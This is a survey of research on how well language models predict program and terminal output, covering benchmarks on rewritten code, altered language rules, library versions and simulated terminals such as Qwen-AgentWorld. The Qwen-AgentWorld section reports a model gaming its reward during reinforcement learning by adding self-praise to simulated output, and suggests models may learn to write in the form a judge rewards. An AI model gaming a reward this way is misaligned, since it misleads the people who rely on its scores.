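A model may get an output right because it has worked through the code or because the code resembles something in its training data. Researchers can test this by rewriting a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. A model that works through the code should give the same answer to both versions.

Rahmani rewrote programs whose output the Code World Model had predicted incorrectly. He split nested expressions into separate assignments and replaced some string methods with loops over single characters, so that more intermediate values appeared in the trace. The model's score rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CRUXEval and from 91.4% to 92% on HumanEval. He rewrote only failures, so the scores could not go down, but the gain shows that some errors depended on how the code was written, even though both versions contained all the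 facts that determine the output.

Names can also affect a model's answers. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues on CodeBERT, an early language model for code. CodeBERT became much worse at analysing programs when Wang and colleagues replaced variable and function names with nonsense or misleading words, even though this does not change how the programs run.

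### Larger programs, slow programs and buggy programs

CRUXEval covers only short Python functions. *SURGE*, by Lyu and colleagues, covers eight kinds of program. The following scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for two of the stronger models in their study, with instructions to reason step by step:

| Kind of program | Problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tasks in seven languages | 150 | 65 to 96, by language | 65 to 92 |
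| Programming contests | 150 | 82 | 80 |
| Whole repositories | 60 | 62 | 54 |
| Scientific computing | 150 | 63 | 49 |
| Slow algorithms | 150 | 41 | 28 |
| Code with bugs | 150 | 17 to 62, by language | 8 to 44 |
| C++ that depends on build settings | 200 | 18 | 14 |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 150 | 34 | 28 |

Both models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The rows are also hard to compare because they are graded differently. For basic tasks and contests, the predicted output must match the real output exactly. For buggy code and the C++ programs, the score measures how much the predicted text overlaps with the real text, so a score of 18 does not mean that 18% of the answers were correct.

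The C++ row is an exception among these tests because the output of those programs depends on the build command. If a prompt omits the build settings, some of the loss comes from hidden configuration. It is impossible to tell from the score alone how much comes from that and how much comes from the model not knowing what a given compiler does.

A program's running time matters even when nothing is hidden from the model. Among the slow algorithms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 74% of programs that take less than half a second to run and on all of those that take between half a second and a second. None of the four models compared was right on any program that takes longer than a second. A processor can perform billions of operations in a second, but a model that reasons in text can write out only a tiny fraction of them. It needs a shortcut, such as recognizing that a program sorts a list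 and writing down the sorted list.

For the proofs, models had to predict whether a proof checker would accept a proof and, if not, what errors it would report. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18 and a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 40. Lyu and colleagues found that stronger models looked for errors and often saw them in correct proofs, while smaller models tended to assume that the proofs were correct. Half of them were, so that assumption helped the smaller models' scores. A model's score for judging code therefore depends partly on how much of the code in the test is faulty.

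### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A natural remedy for hidden configuration is to put the missing fact in the prompt. This raises the highest achievable accuracy to 100%, but the model's actual accuracy improves only if the fact overrides what the model learned in training. For example, a model that has seen `np.uint8(100) + 200` give 300 many times must predict a different result when the prompt includes the line "NumPy 2.2" or a sentence about the new rule.

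Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They changed what the symbols in the programs mean and told the model about the change. They contrast this method with the rewriting studies, such as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), which change a program's text but keep its behaviour.

The benchmark PLSemanticsBench uses a very small version of the programming language C, with only whole numbers, assignments, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the program and a complete set of formal rules for executing it. For instance, one rule is that when both sides of a `+` are numbers, the result is their sum. In terms of the formula y = f(p, x, c), the prompt gives the model f, and the programs use no files, libraries or settings that could differ between machines.

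The researchers then altered the rules in two ways. One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `<` means "greater than". A model that follows the supplied rules will evaluate `7 + 2` as 5, while one that uses the usual meanings will answer 9. The other version replaces the usual symbols with characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely encountered script. The model has to look up what each character means but has no old meaning to ignore.

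Before the main experiment, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the 11 models could read the notation. Each model had to choose the correct description of a rule from five options, and also choose the correct rule for a given description. Most models got nearly everything right, so difficulty reading the notation is unlikely to explain later failures.

The main task was to predict the final values of all variables. On 162 short programs written by people, with a median length of 19 lines, some of the results were as follows:

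| Model | No rules given | Normal rules | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |

QwQ 32B can apply unfamiliar rules, since it reaches 86% with symbols it has hardly ever seen, but it fails when the rules conflict with the ordinary meaning of `+` and `<`. Asking Llama to reason step by step helped greatly under normal rules but not at all under swapped ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of the 11 models whose accuracy hardly dropped under swapped rules, so a model can have this ability, but one cannot assume that a given model does.

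The way the rules are written also affects accuracy. The table shows results for rules that break a calculation into very small steps. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the same language in a second notation, K, whose rules take larger steps. With the swapped rules, QwQ 32B scored 7% in the small-step notation and 71% in K, while o3-mini fell from 63% to 41%. Two prompts with the same information and the same ceiling can therefore lead to very different accuracy.

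Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with longer programs. On 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with normal rules, 47% with new symbols and 39% with swapped ones. The score fell 22 points with new symbols, where there is no habit to overcome, and 30 points with swapped ones, so the main difficulty seems to be applying unfamiliar rules many times over. With the rules in K, the scores were 69%, 49% and 26%, and the conflict with habit accounted for about half of the loss. This split is rough because the new symbols also make the prompt about twice as long in tokens.

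In another task, the models had to list every rule they applied, in order, and the state after each step. Only four of the 11 produced a completely correct list for a short program, and the best result was 35%. This task is much stricter than predicting the final values, because one wrong rule number makes the whole list wrong. Still, the low scores mean that these models seldom give a correct account of the steps, even when they predict the final values correctly.

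A change such as NumPy 2's is milder than a swap of this kind. It affects a few operations instead of almost every operator, and recent models' training data probably included descriptions of it. But users usually give only a version number, so the model has to recall the rule before applying it. PLSemanticsBench puts the rule in the prompt, so it tests only whether the model can apply it. The strongest models it tested are from 2025, and neither this study nor the work on traces tested the leading systems of late 2026, which may well be less likely to fall back on the old rules.

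### Predicting whether a program will fail

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues suspected that the long answers in PLSemanticsBench might explain some of the failures, so they simplified the question. When a program ends, it gives the operating system an exit code, a number that indicates success or an error. In the simplified test, the model only has to predict whether a program will succeed and, if not, identify which rule it breaks.

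One experiment used 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and five faulty copies of each, 2,946 programs in all. Each faulty copy contained one error, such as a division by zero or an undeclared variable. The experiment tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the best did very well on short programs with normal rules. On these programs, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 98% with the normal small-step rules, but only 71% with swapped symbols and 88% with new symbols. On the long generated programs, it scored 90% with the normal rules and 57% with either swapped or new symbols.

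Across all the models, new symbols lowered scores on the short programs more than swapped ones did, with a median loss of 32 percentage points against 19. PLSemanticsBench found the opposite, and the design of this test probably explains much of the difference. The swap leaves words such as `break` and the symbol for remainders unchanged, so of the five errors only division by zero directly involves a swapped symbol. Programs with that error make up a sixth of the set, so a model that missed all of them and nothing else would lose about 17 points, close to the median loss. New symbols replace almost everything, including the word `break`, which would otherwise help a model spot a misplaced `break` statement.

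On the short programs, the three strongest models mostly made the same mistake, which was to declare a faulty program valid. The DeepSeek model did this 549 times in 5,832 predictions, and made fewer than 700 mistakes in total. But five out of six programs in the test are faulty, so the models had far more chances to miss a fault than to report one that wasn't there.

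## Experiments on software versions and changes after training

Predicting the output of `np.uint8(100) + 200` requires knowing which NumPy version is installed and how that version evaluates the expression. Some benchmarks state the version in the prompt and test whether the model can apply that version's rules. Others withhold the version and test whether the model can infer it.

Nearly all of these studies test models on writing code rather than on predicting what existing code will print, so their results are indirect evidence about output prediction.

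### How researchers build a version-specific problem

*VersiCode* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early dataset of this kind, covers more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 versions. Each item gives a library, a version number, a description of what the code should do, and the code with a gap for the model to fill, such as a missing function name.

On a subset with runnable tests, GPT-4o filled single-word gaps correctly 71.15% of the time when the prompt included the version number, and 71.01% when it did not. Deleting the lines that import the libraries lowered its score by about 18 points. The model may have ignored the version number, or the correct word may have been the same in most neighbouring versions, but we can't tell which from these scores.

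For *GitChameleon* (2024), Islah, Gehring and colleagues wrote 116 problems from the change logs of 11 libraries and ran every answer. Even with ten attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved 39.9%, or 43.7% if it could also see the error message from a failed attempt.

One of these problems shows how hard it is to test whether a model knows about a library change. NumPy 1.25.0 deprecated the function `np.alltrue` in favour of `np.all`, so the old name still works but triggers a warning. The task is to check whether all elements of an array are true, and the test compares the answer's result with that of `np.all`. A model that has never learned of the change can therefore pass by using the old name. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) avoids this in its own test set, VersionExec, by running each solution under an old and a new version of the library and dropping every problem whose solution passes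 in both.

### One problem worked through

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, extended the benchmark to 328 problems from 26 libraries. One of them concerns seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. The prompt specifies seaborn 0.13.0 and asks for a function that draws a violin plot with its bandwidth scaled to 1.5. (A violin plot shows a smoothed outline of how values are distributed, and the bandwidth controls the smoothing.) The prompt also supplies the import lines and the first line of the function. GPT-4o-mini completed it with this call:

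`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`

In seaborn 0.12, the parameter `bw` was the normal way to set the bandwidth. Version 0.13.0 deprecated it and introduced `bw_method`, which selects the rule for computing the bandwidth, and `bw_adjust`, which multiplies the result. The call should therefore contain `bw_adjust=1.5`.

To grade an answer, the researchers insert it into a program and run the program with the exact library version given in the prompt. They apply a short visible test, which can serve as feedback to the model, and a larger hidden set of tests, which determines the score. In this example, the answer failed the test with a message to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead of `bw`. The model had used the older parameter even though the prompt included the version number.

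### Success rates with and without documentation

The library versions in GitChameleon 2.0 date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the tested models had probably seen them in training. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model that has seen several versions can use the right one. The large commercial models solved between 48% and 51% of the problems on the first attempt. Some of them also received documentation or, in a separate experiment, feedback from a failed visible test:

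| Model | Version number only | With documentation | After feedback from a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with documentation, 59.4%. A search program chose three pages for each problem and found only about half of the relevant ones, so a model given the right page every time might do better. Feedback from a failed test helped more, perhaps because it can include the names of the correct parameters, as the seaborn message does. Asking for written reasoning first raised o3-mini's score by about six points but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2%.

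Models did best, at 55% to 65%, when a function kept its name but behaved differently, and worst, at 25% to 50%, when a feature existed only in some versions. Behaviour changes are the closest to NumPy's new addition rule, but they were also the rarest type in the benchmark, so the estimate for them is less certain.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It listed the functions in each version and classed a function as stable if its name and parameters never changed between versions, and as evolving otherwise. The models had to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or recall its parameters. They had no tools and could not write out their reasoning.

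Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones. Most wrong answers were real functions from the same library that did not fit the task. Others were anachronisms, functions or parameters missing from the requested version of the library but present in another.

In the task with missing calls, adding a line such as `# requires:numpy==1.26.0` brought no measurable gain for any model family. This matches the result for GPT-4o two years earlier, but the mix of questions may partly explain it. Stable functions outnumber evolving ones by about five to one, and a version number can't help with a function that never changed, so an average over all questions could hide a modest gain on the evolving functions.

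Documentation raised scores by 10 to 20 points. It described what the missing function call should do, with the function's name removed. A change log entry describes how one version differs from another, so this gain doesn't show how much such an entry would help.

### Inferring the version from the code

Software projects usually list their dependencies, the packages they need in order to run, in a file, often with version numbers. In *DI-BENCH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed these lists, including any version numbers, from 581 projects and asked models to recreate them from the source code alone. They then installed the packages the model listed and ran each project's own tests, counting a project as a success only if every test passed.

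For projects small enough to fit in a single prompt, the results were as follows. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers kept GPT-4o's choice of packages but corrected the versions and other details:

| Language | Best model | Its success rate | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with corrected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | DeepSeek V3 | 48.0% | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| JavaScript | DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 43.2% | 67.4% |
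| Rust | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 11.2% | 38.8% |
| C# | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 13.5% | 15.6% |

Some of the failures came from wrong details, such as version numbers, and many of the others came from missing packages. Among GPT-4o's failures on Python, 17.5% involved a version that the installer rejected, and another 14.0% involved a version that installed but did not match the code.

In one example, the code refers to `sklearn.metrics.SCORERS`, a list in older releases of the machine learning library scikit-learn that is missing from later ones. The project used version 1.1.0, but the model specified 1.2.2 or newer, and the tests failed because the installed release did not have the list. As with `np.float_`, the code contained a clue to the version, but the model either missed it or lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

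The success rate is not the probability that the model identifies the installed version. A project may work with dozens of NumPy releases, and the benchmark accepts any of them, including some that would give different results for code the tests don't cover. But the whole project fails if the model omits a single package, even if it got every version right.

### The versions that models choose

When code contains no clue about which software version it uses, a model can only assume a default. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number next to each library they imported.

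In 2,998 of 26,691 uses of a library (11.23%), the models specified a version that matched no published release. They omitted the version in roughly a quarter of the uses, so the share is closer to 15% of the versions they wrote. Most of the invalid versions look plausible. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

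The valid answers cluster on a few releases. `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the answers for it were 2.31.0. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. A model that predicts output based on 1.24.3 will give 300 for `np.uint8(100) + 200`.

Popular releases can have known security flaws. Depending on the model, between 37% and 56% of the tasks included at least one library version listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public register of such flaws. Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's knowledge cutoff. The study's design affects these rates. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and where a model gave no version they assumed the latest release as of February 2026, so the models did not choose all of the affected versions.

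Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws made little difference. Putting a list of recommended versions in the prompt reduced the share of affected tasks to between 11% and 28%, and more programs ran. On a separate set of tasks with tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 7% with its own versions to 46% with the supplied ones. GPT-5.4's own choices usually installed without trouble, and its success rate stayed just below 50%.

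The same chosen versions could also succeed on one machine and fail on another. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs, 91% installed and passed an automatic check of their function calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12. The newer Python no longer includes `distutils`, a module that many older packages need during installation. Predicting whether such a program will start therefore requires knowing both the package versions and the Python version.

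### How recent a model's knowledge is for each library

A model's documentation usually gives one knowledge cutoff, but the training data tends to contain more text about releases that people have had longer to write about. A version released two years before the cutoff appears in many more tutorials and project files than one released the month before. The effective cutoff for a library, meaning the last release whose behaviour the model can reliably predict, may therefore be earlier than the official date and differ between libraries.

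The evidence is indirect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before that model's cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the largest gap, with a cutoff of January 2026 and a median choice from June 2023. That cutoff is uncertain because the researchers obtained it by asking the model.

The preferred releases also differ in age. NumPy 1.24.3 dates from April 2023. For Django REST framework, a package for building web services, 73% of the answers were version 3.14.0, from September 2022. The next feature release came out in March 2024, so projects and tutorials that used 3.14.0 had a year and a half to accumulate. But choosing an old version doesn't prove that a model lacks information about newer ones. It may answer questions about NumPy 2.2 accurately and still write 1.24.3, because that string is more common in its training data.

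In most tests of knowledge, models were less accurate on newer versions. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy declined steadily from releases in 2015 to those in 2023. Cipollone and colleagues found that accuracy on evolving functions fell towards the newest versions, while accuracy on stable ones hardly changed. How close a release was to the model's cutoff did not explain the decline. Larger Qwen models scored higher overall than smaller ones, but their accuracy declined at the same rate. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap in accuracy between stable and evolving functions. Misra and colleagues found no clear effect of release year, though most of their versions date from 2021 to 2023.

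Models sometimes write the numbers of versions released after their training cutoff. Six models in the study of chosen versions wrote `numpy==2.2.5`, a release from April 2025, although their training data ended between April 2024 and January 2025. They probably continued the pattern of earlier numbers. A correct version number is therefore weak evidence that a model knows what the version does.

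### Updates described in the prompt

When a change is too recent for the training data, the user can describe it in the prompt. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested this with 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, including 44 from NumPy 2.0 to 2.2. All the changes came from releases after December 2023. The model received a short description of each change (for example, that a function had been removed from SciPy and users should call its NumPy counterpart) and had to write an example using the updated function.

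With the description alone, an average of 74.64% of answers made some use of the update, and 42.55% of those ran without errors in the new version. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 32% of all answers both used the update and ran. Among answers that used the update, adding the function's full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Asking models to reason first or to check their own code added about 11 points.

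Outdated knowledge caused only some of the failures. Among the answers that did not use the update, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left out the required one. Among the answers that used the update but failed to run, the problems included wrong parameters (26.6%) and invented behaviour (16%). PLSemanticsBench found a similar pattern for long programs.

The study tested 11 models from older families, such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o-mini. Current models may follow a description much more reliably. The task was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the prompt drew attention to a single change, whereas a user seldom knows which of a library's many changes affects their script.

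### Which results apply to output prediction

A high score for writing code can overstate a model's ability to predict output, because a model writing code can avoid expressions whose results depend on the version. For example, `int(np.uint8(100)) + 200` converts the first number to an ordinary Python integer and gives 300 under both NumPy 1 and NumPy 2, so a model that writes this line passes a test in either version without knowing about the new rule. To predict the output of `np.uint8(100) + 200`, the model would need to know the rule.

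A code-writing test can also understate how well a model predicts output, because a model that writes an old name can still describe correctly what that name does in the new version. To write the seaborn call, GPT-4o-mini had to produce the name `bw_adjust` without a reminder. To predict what happens if somebody passes `bw` to seaborn 0.13.0, it would only have to recognize a name already in the question.

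The benchmarks also concentrate on names and parameters. A program that uses a name that no longer exists usually stops with a visible error. NumPy's new addition rule didn't change the name or parameters of any function, so the comparison in LibEvoBench would not detect it. Silent changes like this, which matter most for output prediction, are the least common kind in these studies.

Models that are weak at writing code for recent releases are probably also weak at predicting its output, because both tasks draw on the same stored knowledge. A model that knows little about a release will lack the rules it needs to predict the output. The benchmark percentages can't be applied to prediction with unseen configuration, however, because about half of the answers in GitChameleon 2.0 failed even though the prompt stated the version. Those failures come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning, so they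 don't measure how much unseen configuration limits accuracy.

### An experiment that would test prediction directly

A direct test would start from documented behaviour changes in several libraries, some made before the model's knowledge cutoff and some after. For each change, the experimenter writes a short program and runs it in two containers that are identical except for the library's version. Programs whose output differs form the main set, and the rest serve as controls to catch a model that predicts a change whenever it sees a version number.

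The model then predicts the output for each container from the same three prompts that separate the causes of an error on the NumPy line: the code alone, the code with the version number, and the code with both the version number and the change log entry. Each program appears once with each version, so the ceiling for the code alone is 50% on the main set. The ceiling for the other two prompts is 100% if nothing else about the container affects the output. The experimenter should also count how often the model gets both versions of a program right, because a model that gives the same answer for both versions can reach 50% on single questions but never gets a pair right.

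Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 45% with the code alone, 70% with the version number and 95% with the change log entry. The model still loses 30 points when the prompt states the version. The change log entry recovers 25 of these, so they were lost because the model did not know or recall the rules. The last 5 are probably errors of reasoning.

Sorting the scores for the second prompt by library and release date would also measure the model's effective cutoff for each library. If accuracy dropped for NumPy releases after mid-2024 but for pandas releases only after early 2025, those dates would be more useful to a programmer than the single date in the model's documentation. The model's answers when given only the code would show which version it assumes by default, and whether that is the old release that models write when asked for a version number.

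## Experiments with simulated terminals

In a terminal session, each command runs on a machine that earlier commands may have changed. A language world model has to predict the terminal's output without access to that machine. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, published in June 2026, describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team built such models and tested them against recordings of real sessions.

### How the model simulates a terminal

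At each step the model receives a prompt, every command so far and everything the terminal has displayed. It then writes what the terminal will display next:

ô_(t+1) = M(prompt, o_1 … o_t, a_1 … a_t)

M is the model, a_t is the command at step t, and o_t is the text on the screen before that command. The hat marks a prediction. The text a real terminal produces is f(p, x, c), where the command supplies p and x, and c is the machine's configuration at that moment. The model's only inputs are the prompt and the session history, so its maximum accuracy depends on how much of c can be inferred from them.

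The history of a real terminal session can reveal a lot about the machine's configuration, such as the NumPy version. But when the model simulates the whole session, any version number on the screen is a guess, and later output can at best be consistent with that guess.

The prompt can also describe the machine's initial state. In the team's example, the machine runs Ubuntu 22.04.3 with Linux kernel 5.15.0-134. The prompt lists the exact versions of installed software, including Python 3.10.12, the compiler gcc 11.4.0 and Node 18.17.1, which runs JavaScript programs. The machine has 16 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free, and the session starts in the directory `/workspace`.

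Few users would describe their computer in such detail, but the list still doesn't determine the outputs in the examples from earlier sections. It doesn't mention NumPy, and Python 3.10 can run both NumPy 1 and NumPy 2, so the sum could be 300 or 44. If NumPy is missing, the output is an import error. The list also omits the language setting, so `sort` could put either "Zebra" or "apple" first. The initial state is an optional part of the prompt, so the model sometimes has to predict the output without it.

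The prompt may also contain an instruction about what to simulate. The one in the example sets the free disk space to 2 GB, overriding the initial state. It also specifies that when the user installs PyTorch, a large machine learning library, the download should finish but unpacking should stop because no space is left on the device. The model therefore doesn't need to work out that the installation will fail.

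### What the training teaches

The team trained models of two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, in three stages. The models first learned to continue recorded sessions from terminals, search engines, phones and other environments, drawn from a pool of more than ten million. They then learned to reason in writing before predicting, using 7,094 selected examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 sessions, about 34,000 of them from terminals.

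In the first stage, many outputs mostly repeated the command. The team found that these teach the model little, so only 5% of the text in the most repetitive outputs counted towards training. Outputs with mostly new information, such as the contents of a file, counted in full. But the model can't derive a file's contents if nothing earlier in the session shows them. From many such examples, it can learn what files of that kind usually contain across machines, but not what the file on the machine in the prompt contains.

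During reinforcement learning, another language model supplied 90% of the reward by comparing each prediction with the real output, and automatic checks supplied the rest. The team found that a model could raise its reward by adding self-praise to the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The remedies included the automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judging model.

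Training also improved predictions that don't depend on facts about one machine. In one task, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands) had to set up a mailing list with the mail server Postfix, which kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the extra training, the agent predicted that adding a routing rule would be enough. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that Postfix checks the recipient before applying the routing rules, and it fixed the list of recipients instead. The agent had been missing part of the formula's f, which training can supply.

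Across a set of real terminal tasks, the share of an agent's explicit predictions that matched what the terminal then displayed rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. These figures include only the steps at which the agent chose to make a prediction, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the output in meaning.

### AgentWorldBench and its scores

To compare simulators, the team built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 steps from real sessions in seven environments. About 350 of the steps come from terminals. For these, the team recorded each command and its output as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked through established terminal tasks on real machines. It took five steps from each session (the first, the last and three in between), then kept a random half of all the steps.

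The simulator receives the real history up to the chosen step and predicts the next output. This is easier than simulating a whole session because the simulator's earlier mistakes don't enter the history. This advantage doesn't apply to the first step, where there is no history and the model depends most on the initial state.

A language model then acts as judge. It sees the real output next to the prediction and gives five scores from 1 to 5:

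- format, for whether the text has the layout of a real terminal
- factuality, for whether its content is correct
- consistency, for whether it fits the earlier steps
- realism, for whether it behaves like the real environment
- quality, for whether it is complete without being too long

The team averages the five scores and rescales the result to a maximum of 100. Some of the averages were:

| Model | Terminal | Search |
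|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 57.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, before this training | 55.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35 billion parameters | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, before this training | 46.1 | 26.0 |

Among the models tested, all from June 2026 or earlier, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld had the highest average over all seven environments, but Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, did better on terminals.

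These scores average ratings on five criteria, so a Terminal score of 57.7 doesn't mean that the model predicted 57.7% of the outputs correctly, and one can't calculate that percentage from it. A prediction that gets 4 on every criterion averages 4, but so does one with the wrong content that gets 5 for format, consistency and realism, 4 for quality and 1 for factuality.

To check how much the scores depended on the judge, the team had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score the same predictions. GPT-5.2 gave the lowest scores and Gemini 3 Flash the highest, but all three ranked the simulators in nearly the same order. They also all scored format and consistency highest and factuality lowest. This pattern held under reinforcement learning, where the smaller model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 over 440 training steps while its consistency score rose from 2.81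 to 3.10.

In the Search environment, the model has to predict what a search engine or web page returns. The team attributes the low scores there to constantly changing web content. Stricter scoring may also contribute. The Search judge is less forgiving than the terminal judge and gives no credit for factuality if a prediction contradicts the reference answer, however plausible it looks.

A further experiment suggests that a model can raise its Search score without learning more about the web. When the team applied reinforcement learning to terminal sessions alone, the trained model's Search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Terminal sessions are very unlikely to have taught it what particular web pages say, so it probably learned more general skills, such as keeping track of earlier steps and writing output in the form that the judge rewards.

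### When a plausible answer counts as correct

The judge for terminals applies different standards to different parts of an output:

| Part of the output | Examples | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by the command and the session | results of calculations, a file written earlier in the session | exact match |
| Already on the machine | installed versions, existing files, directory listings | correct format, plausible content |
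| Different on every run | times, process numbers, memory addresses, download speeds | correct format, plausible range |

The team explains the middle row by saying that a simulator "cannot reproduce the exact patch version of gcc in a particular sandbox". The judge's instructions add that the simulator has no access to the real machine and can know only what the session has shown or created. They tell the judge not to penalize a different but reasonable value.

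The plausibility standard makes sense for comparing simulators, because a version number that appears nowhere in the prompt is equally unavailable to all of them, and marking every wrong guess as an error would mostly add noise. But it changes what a score means. Exact matching counts a prediction as correct only if it equals f(p, x, c) for the machine's actual configuration c, while the plausibility standard accepts any output that some reasonable configuration would produce. Suppose a command prints the NumPy version and twenty releases are equally common. The accuracy ceiling for exact predictions is 5%, but all twenty answers meet the plausibility standard.

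Hidden configuration therefore lowers a simulator's score little in this test, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the low factuality scores on terminals, unless the judges often ignored their instructions. A bigger cause is probably mistakes about content that the command and the history did determine.

The running example is hard to classify using the table. Suppose that the machine has NumPy 2.2.0, that the session contains two commands, and that the simulator's first prediction stays in the history. The first command prints the version, and the simulator predicts 1.26.4, which is wrong but plausible. The second prints `np.uint8(100) + 200`, and the simulator predicts 300, which is correct for the version it predicted, but the real machine prints 44. The prediction of 300 should fail the exact match if it is treated as the result of a calculation, but it is as plausible as the predicted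 version if it is treated as a consequence of an unknown version. The standards don't specify which applies, so the score depends on how the judge classifies the line.

Version numbers raise a similar difficulty when the initial state lists them. If the prompt lists gcc 11.4.0 and the simulator predicts gcc 12.2.0, the prediction contradicts the prompt, but the judge's instructions list version numbers as an example of content that only has to be plausible. A judge might still deduct points for the inconsistency, but the instructions don't guarantee it.

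A model can thus score high on AgentWorldBench even if it gets every hidden version wrong. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) instead required exact output in *False Prophets*. On 100 short scripts that depended on missing knowledge, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model predicted the exact output for 41% and Meta's Code World Model for 9%.

### Automatic checks on predictable steps

The team also wrote programs that test a prediction automatically, and these do yield percentages. Each program checks one property of the output. It may check that the simulator followed an instruction in the prompt, that it reported an error where the real command failed, or that it took account of an earlier change, such as a file written several steps before. On terminals, the shares of checks passed were:

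| Model | Followed an instruction | Reported an error | Used an earlier change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0% | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion | 59.0% | 77.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 47.0% | 65.7% | 42.7% |

In the last column, the simulator had the information it needed because the change was in the history, yet even the best model tested missed it in more than 40% of cases. A longer or more accurate description of the machine would not correct such errors.

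*Qwen-AgentWorld* also contains examples in which the larger model used the session history well. In one session, the model had to predict the output of a command that reports a file's size, several steps after the file's contents had appeared on the screen. It counted the characters one by one, including the invisible line breaks, and correctly answered 53 bytes. In another, it had to predict the result of a command that fetched data from a local web server and passed it to a Python tool. Node was not installed, so the server had never started, the request returned nothing, and the Python tool reported an error about empty input. The model worked through all of these steps using one fact about the configuration, that Node was missing, and inferred the rest from how the programs work.

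Models that score higher with the judge don't always pass more of the checks. GPT-5.4 was four points behind the larger Qwen-AgentWorld in the judge's scores for terminals, but it passed more of the checks, 68.1% against 62.6%. On Search, the specialized training raised the larger model's score from 30.8 to 37.8 but lowered its share of checks passed from 63.5% to 59.0%. The two methods use different selections of steps and test different things, so these results don't show that either method is wrong. But a rise in the judge's score is only weak evidence that a model has become more correct.

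The checks provide little evidence about hidden configuration, because the team kept only steps whose output was sufficiently predictable from the session. This excludes most steps that depend on an unlisted package version or an unseen file.

### Does the initial state matter as much as the team claims?

The team lists "State is the bottleneck" among its main findings. They say that without a sufficiently detailed initial state, the simulation becomes less faithful and agents trained in it improve less. Part of this is plausible, because more information about the machine often raises the highest accuracy a model could reach. How much a real model gains has to be measured by experiment.

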